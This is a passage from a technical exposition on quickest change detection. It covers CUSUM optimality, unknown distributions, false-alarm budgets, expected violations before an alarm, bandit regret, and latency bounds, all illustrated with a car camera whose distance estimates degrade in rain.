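Lorden's limit is only approximate at any particular γ. When γ is one million steps, the formula gives a delay of 27.6 steps, but CUSUM with the lower threshold of 12.0 achieves about 24, which is the true minimum by Moustakides's theorem. The difference stays close to three steps as γ grows, so it shrinks as a fraction of the delay.

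Making false alarms ten times rarer adds log 10 / D to the delay, or 4.6 steps in the running example. The size of the shift has a much larger effect. Because D is proportional to the square of the shift, halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation has D = 0.005 and takes roughly 2,800 steps to detect, more than a quarter of the whole run.

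Pollak's version of the problem remained open for much longer. Shiryaev–Roberts detectors come within a constant of the smallest possible delay as γ grows, and with a suitable starting value the gap shrinks to zero. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) solved the problem for every finite γ. Tajer fixes a permitted delay and calculates the longest mean time to false alarm that any monitor can achieve with it, which is an infinite linear problem. The optimal delay is the smallest one for which this time reaches γ. Monitors that come arbitrarily close to the optimum update a weighted version of Rₙ, with weights and thresholds that may change over time. In an example with yes-or-no observations, the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a constant threshold. The gain is small for a monitor with very rare false alarms.

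### When the new distribution is unknown

CUSUM needs the density of the scores after the shift. Engineers may know how the scores behave on dry roads, but they can't know in advance how hard it will rain. A monitor built for the wrong shift keeps its false-alarm guarantee, which depends only on the dry-road scores, but it can become very slow to detect the shift. The table gives mean delays for two versions of CUSUM, both with a threshold of 13.8, next to the delay from Lorden's formula for a monitor built for the true shift.

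| True shift | CUSUM built for a shift of 1 | CUSUM built for a shift of 0.5 | log γ / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| 1 | 28 | 38 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 224 | 107 | 111 |
| 0.25 | about 14,000 | about 830 | 442 |

The monitor built for a shift of 1 subtracts 0.5 from every score to get the log-likelihood ratio. If the mean rises only to 0.25, these ratios average −0.25, and their running total keeps falling back to zero. The monitor then raises an alarm only after a chance streak of high scores, and the average wait is longer than the entire run.

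A simple solution is to build the monitor for the smallest shift that matters. In the table, this lengthens the delay by ten steps at a shift of 1 and shortens it by more than 100 at a shift of 0.5. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a general form of this approach. Under certain conditions, a set of possible distributions contains a least favourable one, and the monitor built for it has the smallest worst-case delay over the set.

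Two other methods adapt to the data. For each possible onset, the generalised likelihood ratio method uses the distribution that best fits the scores since then. The mixture method averages the likelihood ratio over many possible distributions. For standard families of distributions, both achieve a delay of log γ / D to a first approximation, whichever member of the family is the true one. Both require more computation than CUSUM. In general, they have no simple update like CUSUM's, so the monitor must store its past scores, or at least a long window of them.

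### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Some applications need the probability of ever raising a false alarm to be at most δ. In that case, no single upper limit on the delay holds for every time the shift could start.

This is easiest to see in a monitor that runs a separate test for each possible onset. The test for onset k gets a share wₖ of the false-alarm budget, and the shares add up to 1. It raises an alarm when the evidence since step k reaches log(1/δ) + log(1/wₖ). By Ville's inequality, a standard result on fair bets, the chance that this test ever raises a false alarm is at most δwₖ, so the chance for all tests together is at most δ. When a shift comes at step ν, the delay is about

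(log(1/δ) + log(1/wν)) / D.

In a run of 10,000 steps with δ = 1%, every onset can have an equal share of the budget, 1/10,000. The required evidence is then log 100 + log 10,000 = 13.8 and the delay is about 28 steps, both the same as before. But if the monitor may run forever, the budget has to cover infinitely many onsets, so their shares must shrink towards zero. With wₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), the delay is about 44 steps for an onset at step 6,000, 64 at step one million and 92 at step one billion.

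A better design can slow this growth but can't stop it. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, the chance of one in a given block of m steps approaches zero as the block moves further into the future. By the second step of Lai's proof, if the shift begins at the start of a late enough block, the chance of an alarm within m steps is also close to zero. This is true for every m, so the average delay exceeds any given number if the shift begins late enough.

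Polunchenko and Tartakovsky discuss a compromise that limits the probability of a false alarm within any window of a fixed length, given no earlier false alarm. Engineers could allow 1% for every 10,000 steps, for example. This allowance never runs out, so the detection delay can stay bounded. For the usual detectors with independent scores and a large γ, this limit is nearly interchangeable with one on the mean time to a false alarm. With dependent scores, the mean time can be long even if false alarms are common in some periods.

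### A monitor that knows neither distribution

In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) limit the total probability of a false alarm without knowing the old or the new distribution. Their monitor ranks each new score among n stored calibration scores. If nothing has changed, the ranks seen so far determine the exact probability of each possible next rank. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on the next rank at these fair odds. It raises an alarm when its money reaches 1/δ. Without a shift, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ.

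Their theorem for a shift at step ν says that, with probability at least 1 − δ − β, the alarm comes after the shift begins and the delay is at most a constant times

r + √((ν − 1)r), where r = log(eν / (δβΔ)) / Δ².

Here β is a chosen failure probability. In the simplest version, Δ measures the gap between one half and the chance that a new score exceeds an old one. In the running example, Δ is 0.26. When the shift starts late, the second term dominates, so a quiet period before the shift that is 100 times as long makes the bound a little more than ten times as large.

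The square root comes from how the monitor learns to bet. Before the shift, no bet is profitable, so its bets stay near zero. Its learning rule also makes smaller adjustments as data accumulates, so if the shift comes late, the monitor increases its bets slowly. In the proof, T steps of shifted data increase the logarithm of the monitor's money by an amount proportional to Δ²T² / (ν + T). When T is much smaller than ν, this is approximately Δ²T² / ν, so reaching a fixed target takes a number of steps proportional to √ν.

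Kuang and Xia prove only an upper bound, so the delay may not have to grow this fast. When the distributions are known, logarithmic growth is enough. The bound is also far too loose to use as a numerical estimate, because the proof requires a constant of at least 2,048. For a shift at step 6,000, with δ = 1% and β = 5%, the bound on the delay would be more than three million steps, and the theorem also requires an enormous calibration set. The bound shows how the delay can grow with the time before the shift, but estimating the delay in a 10,000-step drive requires other evidence.

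A more basic problem with fixed calibration data is that running the monitor longer provides no more information about the old distribution, so there may never be enough evidence that the new scores are different. For a Gaussian mean that shifts by μ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor with n calibration scores and a distribution-free false-alarm budget of δ has at most a Φ(√n·μ − z) probability of ever raising an alarm, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function and z is its 1 − δ quantile. With 999 calibration scores, δ = 1% and a shift of 0.05, this maximum is 23%. For a shift of 1, it is so close to 100% that the difference doesn't matter in practice. The mean delay is still infinite in both cases, because some runs never produce an alarm. For such monitors, a delay bound that holds with high probability makes more sense than an average.

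The false-alarm budget here is an average over calibration sets, though a user might prefer one that holds for the calibration set actually in use, whatever the old distribution was. Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor with this stronger guarantee would detect any shift with probability at most δ. It would have to allow for the possibility that the old distribution nearly always produced scores like the new ones and that the calibration set was an unlikely sample from it, so it could hardly ever raise an alarm.

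### Dependent scores and a wrong baseline

The 28-step figure and CUSUM's exact optimality assume that the scores are independent and that the designer knows both distributions. Small errors in the designer's model of the old distribution mainly affect false alarms. If the mean score on dry roads is actually 0.1 instead of 0, the average time to a false alarm drops from 6.4 million steps to about 500,000.

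Dependence between scores can do much more damage. Consecutive camera frames resemble each other, so one unusual scene produces a series of high scores, and CUSUM counts each as new evidence. If the correlation between scores is 0.5 at one step apart and halves with each further step, the mean time to false alarm falls from millions of steps to roughly a thousand, or less than two minutes of driving.

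The remedy is to calculate each log-likelihood ratio from the score's distribution given all earlier scores. Lai proved that, under some technical conditions, this generalised CUSUM still achieves the shortest possible delay to a first approximation. D is then the long-run average evidence per step. The method requires a model of how each frame depends on the previous ones, both on dry roads and in rain. The false-alarm guarantee depends on the accuracy of the dry-road model.

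## How many violations to expect before the alarm, and which shift size causes most

In the running example, the alarm comes about 28 steps after the onset on average. If rain raises the violation rate to 40%, the expected number of violations before the fallback takes over is at most 28 × 0.40, or about 11. Multiplying two averages often gives a wrong answer, but this bound is valid as long as the violation rate at each step, given everything the monitor has seen before it, is at most 40%.

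The proof depends on timing. Step t is exposed if the shift has begun and the monitor has raised no alarm by step t − 1. The monitor's first t − 1 observations settle this, so it is already certain whether step t counts when the step begins. If the chance of a violation at step t is at most p whatever those observations were, then

P(step t is exposed and has a violation) ≤ p × P(step t is exposed).

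Adding up both sides over all steps from the onset gives

expected violations from onset to alarm ≤ p × mean delay.

The score and the violation at the same step may be related, for example when a raindrop both blurs the image and spoils the distance estimate. The proof still holds because the alarm step counts as exposed. If the fallback could act within the same step, that step's score would determine whether its violation counts, and the proof would fail.

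The calculation for excess violations uses p − α instead of p, which gives 28 × 0.35 = 9.8. Engineers who know only that the old and new distributions are within ε = 38.3% of each other after every history can use ε in place of p − α, which gives 28 × 0.383, or about 10.7.

The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so the product limits that probability too. If a violation means leaving the safe set, and its probability is at most 0.1% per exposed step, then the probability that the car leaves the safe set before the alarm is at most 2.8%.

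If the car can cause its own shifts, the mean delay has to be Lorden's worst-case average. The proof then works separately for each history before the onset.

### Why an average rate is not enough

In the earlier example of rainy drives, multiplying the average rate by the average delay gave 4 violations, but the expected number was 7.2. The error can be much larger. Let p be the average rate and m the mean delay, and suppose that only a share s of shifts cause violations. These shifts have a rate of p/s and a delay of m/s, while the monitor detects the others almost immediately. The product of the averages is pm, but the expected number of violations is s × (p/s) × (m/s) = pm/s. If half of all shifts are harmless, the expected number is twice the product. The smallest possible s is p, because no rate can exceed 100%, and the expected number is then m. An average rate alone therefore can't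 guarantee fewer than one violation per exposed step.

Such a combination is plausible for a camera. A monitor that tracks image brightness reacts quickly to new street lighting, which may not affect the distance estimates, and slowly to a thin film of dirt that ruins them. The safe procedure is to multiply the violation rate by the detection delay for each type of shift, then take the average of the products, or the maximum if the frequency of each type is unknown.

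### An early use in factories

Factories have used this kind of calculation since 1956, when Acheson J. Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, sampling interval and alarm limits that roughly maximize a production line's average income. According to *Realistic economic design of Shewhart control charts*, his model assumed that the line could develop only one fault, after an exponentially distributed time.

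*Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) gives a formula of this type for monitors that judge each sample on its own. Suppose an inspector takes a sample every hour, and each sample after the fault has a 25% chance of revealing it. Detection takes four samples on average, and the first comes about half an hour after the fault, so the average delay is about 3.5 hours. If the fault raises the cost of production from 100 to 250 an hour, as in several of the paper's test cases, the delay costs 3.5 × 150 = 525.

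In 1986, Lorenzen and Vance extended the formula to monitors that accumulate evidence. They used the mean delay of a monitor that starts fresh when the fault arises, although a real monitor still carries evidence from earlier samples. In Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi's simulations of moving-average monitors, this simplification made the calculated cost wrong by up to 20%, and the error generally grew with the length of the monitor's memory. A CUSUM monitor's average delay is longest when it starts fresh, so using that delay in the product still gives an upper bound.

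### The most damaging shift is a small one

A large shift causes many violations per step but is easy to detect, while a small one causes few per step but can go undetected for the whole run. This trade-off is easiest to calculate for a monitor that tracks violations directly. Such a monitor needs the true distance after each step, which a test car could measure with a laser scanner.

Suppose the violation rate rises from α to q. CUSUM then adds log(q/α) for every violation and log((1 − q)/(1 − α)) for every step without one. For a rise from 5% to 25%, these values are +1.61 and −0.24, so nine violations in quick succession are enough to cross the threshold of 13.8. The average evidence per step after the shift is

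D = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)).

The table approximates the mean delay as log γ / D. The violations are independent, the shift begins at step 1 of a 10,000-step run, and each row uses a monitor built for exactly that row's shift.

| Rise in violation rate (percentage points) | log γ / D (steps) | Exposed steps in the run | Expected excess violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | 25 | 9 |
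| 20 | 61 | 61 | 12 |
| 10 | 197 | 197 | 20 |
| 5 | 669 | 669 | 33 |
| 2 | 3,669 | 3,669 | 73 |
| 1.2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 54,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 million | 10,000 | 10 |

A rise of 1.2 points causes about ten times as many extra violations before the alarm as a rise of 20 points. The last violation before the alarm can carry the total past the threshold, so a strict upper limit on the mean delay is slightly higher, at 69 steps instead of 61 for the 20-point rise. Near the peak, the figures are too high because alarm times vary, and the end of the run cuts off the longest delays without lengthening the short ones. Correcting for this lowers the maximum to roughly 100.

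The peak has to lie where the mean delay equals the length of the run. For smaller rises, the exposed time is fixed at the whole run, so the damage grows with the rise. For larger ones, the damage is the rise times log γ / D, and this falls as the rise grows because D grows faster than in proportion to it. For a small rise Δ, D is close to Δ² / (2α(1 − α)), so

expected excess ≈ the smaller of ΔT and 2α(1 − α) log γ / Δ.

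The two expressions are equal at

Δ = √(2α(1 − α) log γ / T), where the excess is √(2α(1 − α) T log γ).

For the example, this gives a rise of 1.15 points and 115 excess violations, close to the 1.2 points and 119 in the table. The number of violations in a run without a shift has a standard deviation of 22, and the maximum is about 5.3 times that.

The maximum expected number of excess violations grows with the square root of the run's length, so its effect on the run's average violation rate shrinks as runs get longer. In an hour of driving, or 36,000 steps, the shift that causes the most excess violations raises the violation rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, but it causes about 220 of them. Changing the alarm threshold has little effect on the maximum. If the engineers accept ten times as many false alarms, it falls by only 9%.

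No real monitor is built for every shift at once. A CUSUM built for a five-point rise takes about 9,000 steps on average to detect a two-point rise, compared with 3,669 in the table.

The worst shift also depends on which violations do harm. Suppose one bad distance estimate is harmless, but three in a row make the car brake too late. A total camera failure triggers the alarm after five steps, and those steps contain three overlapping runs of three violations. The 1.2-point rise adds only about 1.1 such runs over all 10,000 steps. By this measure the total failure is worse, although it causes fewer than five excess violations.

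Waiting for violations is unacceptable when each one is a serious accident. If the nominal rate is one in 100,000 per step, the most damaging shift multiplies it by about 48 and causes nearly five accidents in a run. In such cases, engineers need a monitor that tracks something more frequent than accidents, such as the image scores.

The square-root limit still applies if the monitored data show whether a violation occurred. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that ε is at most √(D/2). Suppose ε is the most by which the violation rate can rise, and the mean delay is log γ / D. The expected excess is then at most

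√(T log γ / 2),

which is 263 for the example. This covers shifts of any size and data of any kind. If the monitor sees only a signal related to the violations, the evidence in that signal can be far smaller than the harm, and the limit no longer holds.

### Recalibrating after an alarm

Liang and colleagues find the same square root for a method that recalibrates after an alarm instead of switching to a fallback. Their algorithm, DriftOCP, divides time into rounds that triple in length, starting at 3 steps, and sets each round's margin from the errors in the previous round. During a round, it compares the number of violations since each possible starting step with the number expected at rate α. It raises an alarm if the difference, divided by the square root of the number of steps since that step, exceeds a threshold σ. Without checking every starting step, deviations above and below the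 target violation rate could cancel out.

A rise of Δ in the violation rate produces about Δk extra violations in k steps, so the alarm comes after roughly (σ/Δ)² steps if the round lasts that long. By then, there have been about σ²/Δ extra violations. The paper's experiments used σ = 4 and a nominal rate of 10%. With these settings, a total failure takes 20 steps to detect. A ten-point rise takes about 1,600 steps and causes about 160 extra violations.

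The algorithm causes excess violations even after a correct alarm. It keeps the old margin for three more steps, then sets a new one from those three errors. The smallest margin that meets a 5% target on them is the largest of the three, and a new error exceeds it with probability 25%. That margin applies for nine steps. The next margin is set from nine errors and has a violation rate of 10% for 27 steps. Together, these two margins add about three excess violations, as many as a few more steps of delay would.

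For a run with N abrupt changes, the √((N + 1)T) bound mentioned earlier limits what Liang and colleagues call regret, which is the expected sum of the absolute deviations from the target coverage, given the past. Uncertainty in the estimated margin produces regret of order √T even without any change, and three changes double the bound.

For gradual changes, the bound on regret depends instead on V, the sum of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between the error distributions at successive steps. The bound is of order √T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The second term comes from a trade-off between random variation and drift. If the algorithm calibrates on the last w steps, random variation shifts its coverage by about 1/√w, while drift during those steps shifts it by about wV/T. The two are equal when w is (T/V)^(2/3), and adding up the error over T steps gives V^(1/3) T^(2/3).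 With T = 10,000 and V = 0.2, this second term is about 270, while the term for a single abrupt change is about 140. Both figures leave out constants, so they compare only the growth of the bounds. As with abrupt changes, a proven lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

Regret counts excessive caution as well as excess violations. A region that always allows every possible distance never causes a violation, but at α = 5% its regret is 500 over 10,000 steps. An upper bound on regret is therefore an upper bound on expected excess violations. The lower bounds on regret don't imply a minimum number of excess violations, because a method can avoid violations by making its regions very wide.

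Low regret does not make a region useful either. Take a region that contains the first 95 centimetres of every metre between 0 and 100 metres. If distances vary smoothly over that range, the region contains the true distance about 95% of the time in any weather, but it gives the controller almost no information about when to brake. Liang and colleagues use a similar construction to explain why one of their lower bounds, for methods that also retrain the model during operation, covers only regions made of a limited number of intervals. For those methods, their upper bound on regret requires that changing one training example barely affects the predictions.

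All these theorems assume independent steps, so they don't apply directly to consecutive camera frames.

### The same losses in bandit problems

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. If the rewards change, the learner may keep choosing an arm that is no longer the best. Regret then accumulates at each step until the learner detects the change, much as excess violations accumulate before the alarm.

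*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary learner with a change detector, and both restart from scratch after an alarm. The learner soon tries bad-looking arms too rarely to detect an improvement in one of them, so the procedure uses a share f of its steps to try all the arms in turn.

Their bound on regret separates the sources of loss. In the table, C is the largest possible loss per step, A is the number of arms, N is the number of changes, and R(n) is the learner's regret over n steps without a change. On each arm, the probability of a false alarm between changes is at most δ₁. The probability that a change goes undetected beyond the latency, the detector's allowed delay, is at most δ₂. The example assumes 10,000 steps, two arms, one change, rewards between 0 and 1, δ₁ = δ₂ = 1/10,000, a latency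 of 50 observations per arm, and f = 10%.

| Source of loss | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | C T A (N + 1) δ₁ | 4 |
| Detection later than the latency | C T N δ₂ | 1 |
| Delay up to the latency | C × sum of the latencies in steps | 1,000 |
| Forced trials of every arm | C (f T + (N + 1) A) | 1,004 |
| Ordinary learning | (N + 1) R(T/(N + 1)) | about 2,330 |

The row for delay again multiplies the rate by the delay, but uses the latency instead of the mean. The row for late detection covers the remaining cases by assuming the maximum loss for the entire run. The last row uses the paper's regret bound for UCB, a common learner.

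The share f affects two rows in opposite directions. At 10%, the procedure tries each arm once every 20 steps, so 50 observations take 1,000 steps. Halving f would halve the regret from the trials and double the delay. Total regret is smallest when the trials and the delay contribute about equally, which happens at f = 10% in the example. The latency grows with log T, and with this choice of f, total regret grows as √(A N T log T). The best f depends on the number of changes, which the learner doesn't know, so the procedure raises f after each alarm.

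Huang and colleagues also prove that every procedure has regret of at least order √(A N T) on some problem. A procedure given the exact times of the changes could reach this bound. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of √(log T), so in the worst case, not knowing these times increases regret relatively little. The upper bound requires changes of a minimum size, with enough time between them to detect one and collect fresh data before the next.

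Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, isolate the loss due to detection more directly. They compare their procedure with an ideal version that restarts the same learner at each true change. The loss from ordinary learning cancels in this comparison, so the bound includes only the forced trials, the mean detection delays, the false alarms and the missed changes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each step of delay reduces the total reward by at most 1.

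In their problem, each arm has its own hidden dynamics, and its rewards vary even when nothing has changed. The detector needs more data to distinguish this variation from a real change. The bound grows with the square root of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before an arm's past state stops affecting its current one, and its constants are very large. They simulate runs of 100,000 steps with three arms, in which at least one arm's average reward moves by 0.6 at each change. Even with a mixing time of one step, their formula requires a detection window of about 131,000 observations, which is longer than the run. The theorem describes how the loss grows over very long runs, but it doesn't limit the loss in the simulated ones.

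*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many other kinds of bandit problem. Some of its experiments break the theorem's condition on the time between changes, in some cases with about 660 changes expected in 50,000 steps. The procedure still had lower regret than its competitors, but it missed more changes and its advantage narrowed.

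Their experiments with gradual drift resemble the small rises in the earlier table. They compared their procedure with WeightUCB, which gives old data less weight, and they gave WeightUCB the true amount of drift. At the slowest drift tested, WeightUCB had 7.3 times as much regret as their procedure in one type of problem and 3.4 times as much in another. A slow drift is hard to distinguish from noise, but it also does little harm to a learner that ignores it for a while. With faster drift, WeightUCB did better than their procedure in two of the three types of problem.

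### Harm that the monitor cannot see

Suppose a camera estimates distance from the apparent width of the car ahead. A car 1.8 metres wide at 24 metres looks as wide as one 1.5 metres wide at 20 metres. If the vehicle enters a region where cars are narrower and drive proportionally closer together, the images may have the same distribution as before. The camera then estimates 24 metres when the true distance is 20, an error of twice the two-metre margin. A monitor that uses only the images cannot detect this at any threshold.

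The alarm time depends only on the monitored signal, so a shift that leaves the distribution of that whole signal unchanged doesn't change the probability of an alarm within the next k steps. In the running example, the probability of a false alarm over a whole run is at most about 1%. If such an invisible shift at step 6,000 raises the violation rate from 5% to 40%, the remaining 4,001 steps add about 1,400 excess violations, compared with a product bound of 9.8 for the visible shift.

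If the run had no end, the mean delay in detecting an invisible shift would be about the mean time to false alarm. If false alarms are made ten times rarer, the delay and the expected loss for such a shift both become about ten times as large, while the delay for a visible shift grows by only a few steps.

Gerogiannis and colleagues describe a similar problem in bandits where the learner chooses several items at once and sees only their total reward. If one item's average reward rises by 0.2 and another's falls by 0.2, the average total stays the same for any choice that includes both. Testing every item at least once can therefore miss a change, so they test enough different combinations that any change in the average rewards alters at least one average total. With eight items chosen three at a time, this takes eight combinations, whereas three would cover every item.

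For the camera, the corresponding remedy is to check some of the true distances. Suppose the car measures one in every 100 steps with a separate sensor and runs CUSUM on the resulting record of violations. A mean time to false alarm of one million steps is then 10,000 checks, so a threshold of 9.2 is enough. A rise in the violation rate from 5% to 40% takes about 17 checks, or 1,700 steps, to detect. This reduces the expected excess from 1,400 violations to about 580. Checking every tenth step would reduce it to about 70.

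## The probability that the alarm comes within a deadline

Some systems tolerate a few bad steps and then fail. Suppose the car can run on faulty distance estimates for at most 40 steps, or four seconds, and still brake in time. CUSUM's mean delay in the running example is 28 steps, but about 12% of its alarms come after the 40-step deadline. With a deadline of 60 steps, just under 1% come too late.

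If we know only that the mean delay is 28 steps, the delays could be much worse. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can reach a given multiple of its mean. Here it shows that at most 68% of delays exceed 40 steps, and the bound falls to 1% only at about 2,800 steps, or nearly five minutes of driving.

### From a worst-case mean to a probability

Lorden's criterion is stronger than a limit on the ordinary mean delay, because it limits the mean delay after every possible history. Call this limit d, which is 28 for CUSUM. Suppose it has rained for 2d steps without an alarm. The same scores could have come from a dry period, with the rain starting only now. The coming scores have the same distribution in both cases, and Lorden's limit covers every history, so the mean remaining delay is still at most d.

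By Markov's inequality, at most half of all delays exceed 2d steps. Of those, at most half last for another 2d steps, and so on:

P(delay > 2kd) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ.

A tail that shrinks by a constant factor like this is called geometric. The argument assumes that the scores after the onset are independent of the earlier ones, and that any scores that can occur in rain can also occur on dry roads. Without the second assumption, a stretch of rainy scores might not be a possible dry history, in which case Lorden's criterion would not cover it.

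For CUSUM, the bound on the probability of no alarm halves every 56 steps, so it falls below 1% after seven halvings, or 392 steps. Using blocks of 70 steps reduces this to 350 steps. The true figure is about 59 steps, so the argument is crude, but it works for any monitor whose Lorden value is known.

Pollak's criterion does not support the same argument, because it averages over the histories that dry roads produce. Suppose a monitor detects rain from a single image unless glare saturates it, in which case the software restarts and misses the next 2,700 steps. Suppose also that glare saturates one dry image in a billion but one wet image in a hundred. Then 99% of delays last one step and most of the others last about 2,700, so the mean is about 28 steps.

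Pollak's value is also about 28, since a restart just before the onset is too rare to affect it. But 1% of delays exceed 2,000 steps, while under the geometric tail for d = 28 fewer than one in ten billion would. Lorden's value for this monitor is above 2,700, because the rain could begin just as a restart begins.

### Latency

In *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) minimise the deadline, which they call the latency. They limit the probability of a false alarm during a run of T steps to a small value δF, and the probability of a late alarm to a small value δD. The latency is the smallest number of steps that the delay exceeds with probability at most δD, wherever in the run the shift begins, unless it begins so late that the run ends before the deadline. They also require the monitor to work when T is unknown.

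Their monitor is CUSUM with a threshold that rises slowly. At step n the threshold is

log(ζ(r) nʳ / δF), where ζ(r) = 1 + 2⁻ʳ + 3⁻ʳ + …

and r is any number above 1. With r = 2 and δF = 1%, the threshold is 5.1 at step 1, 14.3 at step 100 and 23.5 at step 10,000.

The false-alarm guarantee follows from the budget argument used earlier for separate tests. Here an onset at step k gets a fraction 1/(ζ(r) kʳ) of the budget. These fractions add up to 1 over all k, so the guarantee holds for a run of any length.

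To bound the latency, let b be the threshold at the end of the run. If the monitor is still silent ℓ steps after the onset, the log-likelihood ratios since the onset add up to less than b. For any θ between 0 and 1, a form of Markov's inequality called the Chernoff bound gives

P(no alarm within ℓ steps) ≤ exp(θb − ℓ|Λ(θ)|).

Here Λ(θ) is the logarithm of the average, after the shift, of the old density divided by the new one, raised to the power θ. It is negative, so the bound shrinks exponentially with ℓ. In the running example |Λ(θ)| is θ(1 − θ)/2, and the best choice of θ gives

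latency ≤ 2(√log(1/δD) + √(log(1/δD) + b))².

With both probabilities at 1% and r = 2, this is 111 steps, or 11 seconds.

Much of that is avoidable. For Gaussian scores, calculating the probability of a low sum exactly, instead of using the Chernoff bound, lowers the figure to 92 steps. Alternatively, setting r to 1.1 lowers the Chernoff figure to 93. Engineers who know that a run lasts 10,000 steps don't need a rising threshold. The constant threshold of 13.8 also keeps the false-alarm probability below 1%, and the exact calculation then guarantees a latency of 66 steps.

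The rising threshold also makes later shifts harder to detect, because the alarm requires more evidence by then. The worst time for a shift to begin is therefore no longer the first step, as it is with a constant threshold.

### How short the latency can be

Huang and Veeravalli prove that every monitor's latency is at least

(1/K) × (log T + log(1/δF) + log(1 − δF − δD)),

up to terms that become negligible as T grows. K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the shift, and is never smaller than the KL divergence. The proof follows the same two steps as Lai's, with blocks as long as the latency. The false-alarm probabilities of the blocks add up to at most δF, so at least one block has a very small share, and the shift begins there.

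The rising-threshold monitor's latency also grows with log T, but the constants differ greatly. K is 1 in the running example, so the formula gives about 14 steps, while the upper bound is 111. A run ten times as long adds 2.3 steps to the formula's result and 13 to the upper bound.

Huang and Veeravalli describe the lower bound as loose and suspect this is mainly because it also applies to monitors that know T. In the running example, a good part of the gap comes from the general inequalities used in the bound. Replacing them with the best test for Gaussian scores gives a stricter limit by the same block argument. A run of 10,000 steps contains 277 full blocks of 36 steps, so some block has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%/277, or 0.0036%. At that false-alarm probability, the best possible test on 36 scores detects the shift with probability 97.9%. A latency of 36 steps would require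 at least 98%, so no monitor can have a latency below 37 steps, even if it knows both distributions and the length of the run.

### Latency when the distributions are unknown

*Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) replaces CUSUM with generalised likelihood ratio tests. When both the old and new distributions are unknown, the test measures, for each possible time of the shift, how much better the scores fit one mean before it and another after it than a single mean throughout. The designer only needs to know a number σ such that the scores' tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Scores between 0 and 1 always meet this condition with σ = 0.5.

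| What the designer knows | Threshold at step 10,000 | Guaranteed latency |
|---|---|---|
| Both distributions | 23.5 | 111 steps |
| The dry-road distribution | 36.9 | 141 steps |
| Neither | 74.5 | 1,192 steps |

All three rows use the running example with both error probabilities at 1%. Not knowing how rain affects the scores adds only 30 steps to the guaranteed latency. Not knowing the dry-road distribution either adds far more, and the last row also requires at least 1,192 dry steps before the shift to establish what normal scores look like. More dry data lowers the guaranteed latency, but never below 596 steps.

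Part of that extra latency comes from the looseness of the proved bound. Huang and Veeravalli simulated 200,000 runs for each of several onsets, with the same Gaussian shift from 0 to 1. When neither distribution was known, the simulated latency was much further below its bound than in the other cases, but it still exceeded the latency of the test that was given the dry-road distribution.

Huang and Veeravalli limited the computation in their simulations by considering only onsets within the last 700 steps. The guarantees cover only shifts that change the mean, so rain that made the scores more variable without changing their mean could go undetected.

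### Adding up only the last m scores

If an alarm is useless more than m steps after the shift, a natural monitor uses only the evidence from the last m steps. The finite moving average test does this by raising an alarm when the last m log-likelihood ratios add up to at least a threshold h. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, 2017) analyses this test.

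Let F₀(h) be the probability that such a sum stays below h when all m scores come from the old distribution, and F₁(h) the same probability when all come from the new one. Then over N consecutive steps,

P(false alarm) ≤ 1 − F₀(h)ᴺ and P(delay > m) ≤ F₁(h).

The first bound is the false-alarm probability if the N sums were independent. The sums overlap, so when one is low, its neighbours tend to be low too. This makes it more likely that all of them stay below the threshold h, so the true false-alarm probability can only be smaller than the bound. The second bound uses the sum m steps after the onset, which contains all the new scores and no old ones. If the monitor is late, that sum must have been below h.

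In the running example, a false-alarm probability of 1% over 10,000 steps allows each sum about a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. The threshold is therefore 4.75 standard deviations above the dry-road mean. Rain raises the mean of the sum by √m standard deviations within m steps, so the probability that the alarm takes more than m steps is at most Φ(4.75 − √m).

| Deadline | Moving average, proved bound | CUSUM, proved bound | CUSUM, estimated |
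|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 61% | 80% | 63% |
| 40 steps | 5.8% | 16% | 6% |
| 60 steps | 0.14% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The proved bound for CUSUM uses a threshold of 13.8, which a simple argument shows is enough for 1% false alarms. The last column uses 12.0, at which the false-alarm probability is actually about 1%. With the lower threshold, CUSUM performs almost as well as the moving average at 20 and 40 steps, so the moving average's advantage there comes mostly from its tighter proof. The tighter proof matters in practice because engineers set thresholds from the bounds they can prove, as Egea-Roca and colleagues point out.

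In the running example, the moving average needs a deadline of 51 steps for a late-alarm probability of 1%. No monitor can achieve that probability with a deadline under 37 steps, so the shortest possible deadline is between 37 and 51 steps.

The bound on the probability of a late alarm holds whatever happened before the shift, because the sum it depends on includes no scores from before the onset. It therefore also applies when a car's own actions cause the shift.

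The window has to match the deadline. With a 60-step window, the guarantee for a 40-step deadline weakens from 5.8% to 34%, because a third of the scores in the window at the deadline are still from before the shift. Noonan (2021), in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, notes that for a shift in a Gaussian mean, the designer can set the threshold on the sum of scores without knowing the shift's size. But the deadline the monitor can meet depends on that size. If the mean rises by 0.5 instead of 1, the 1% deadline is 201 steps instead of 51.

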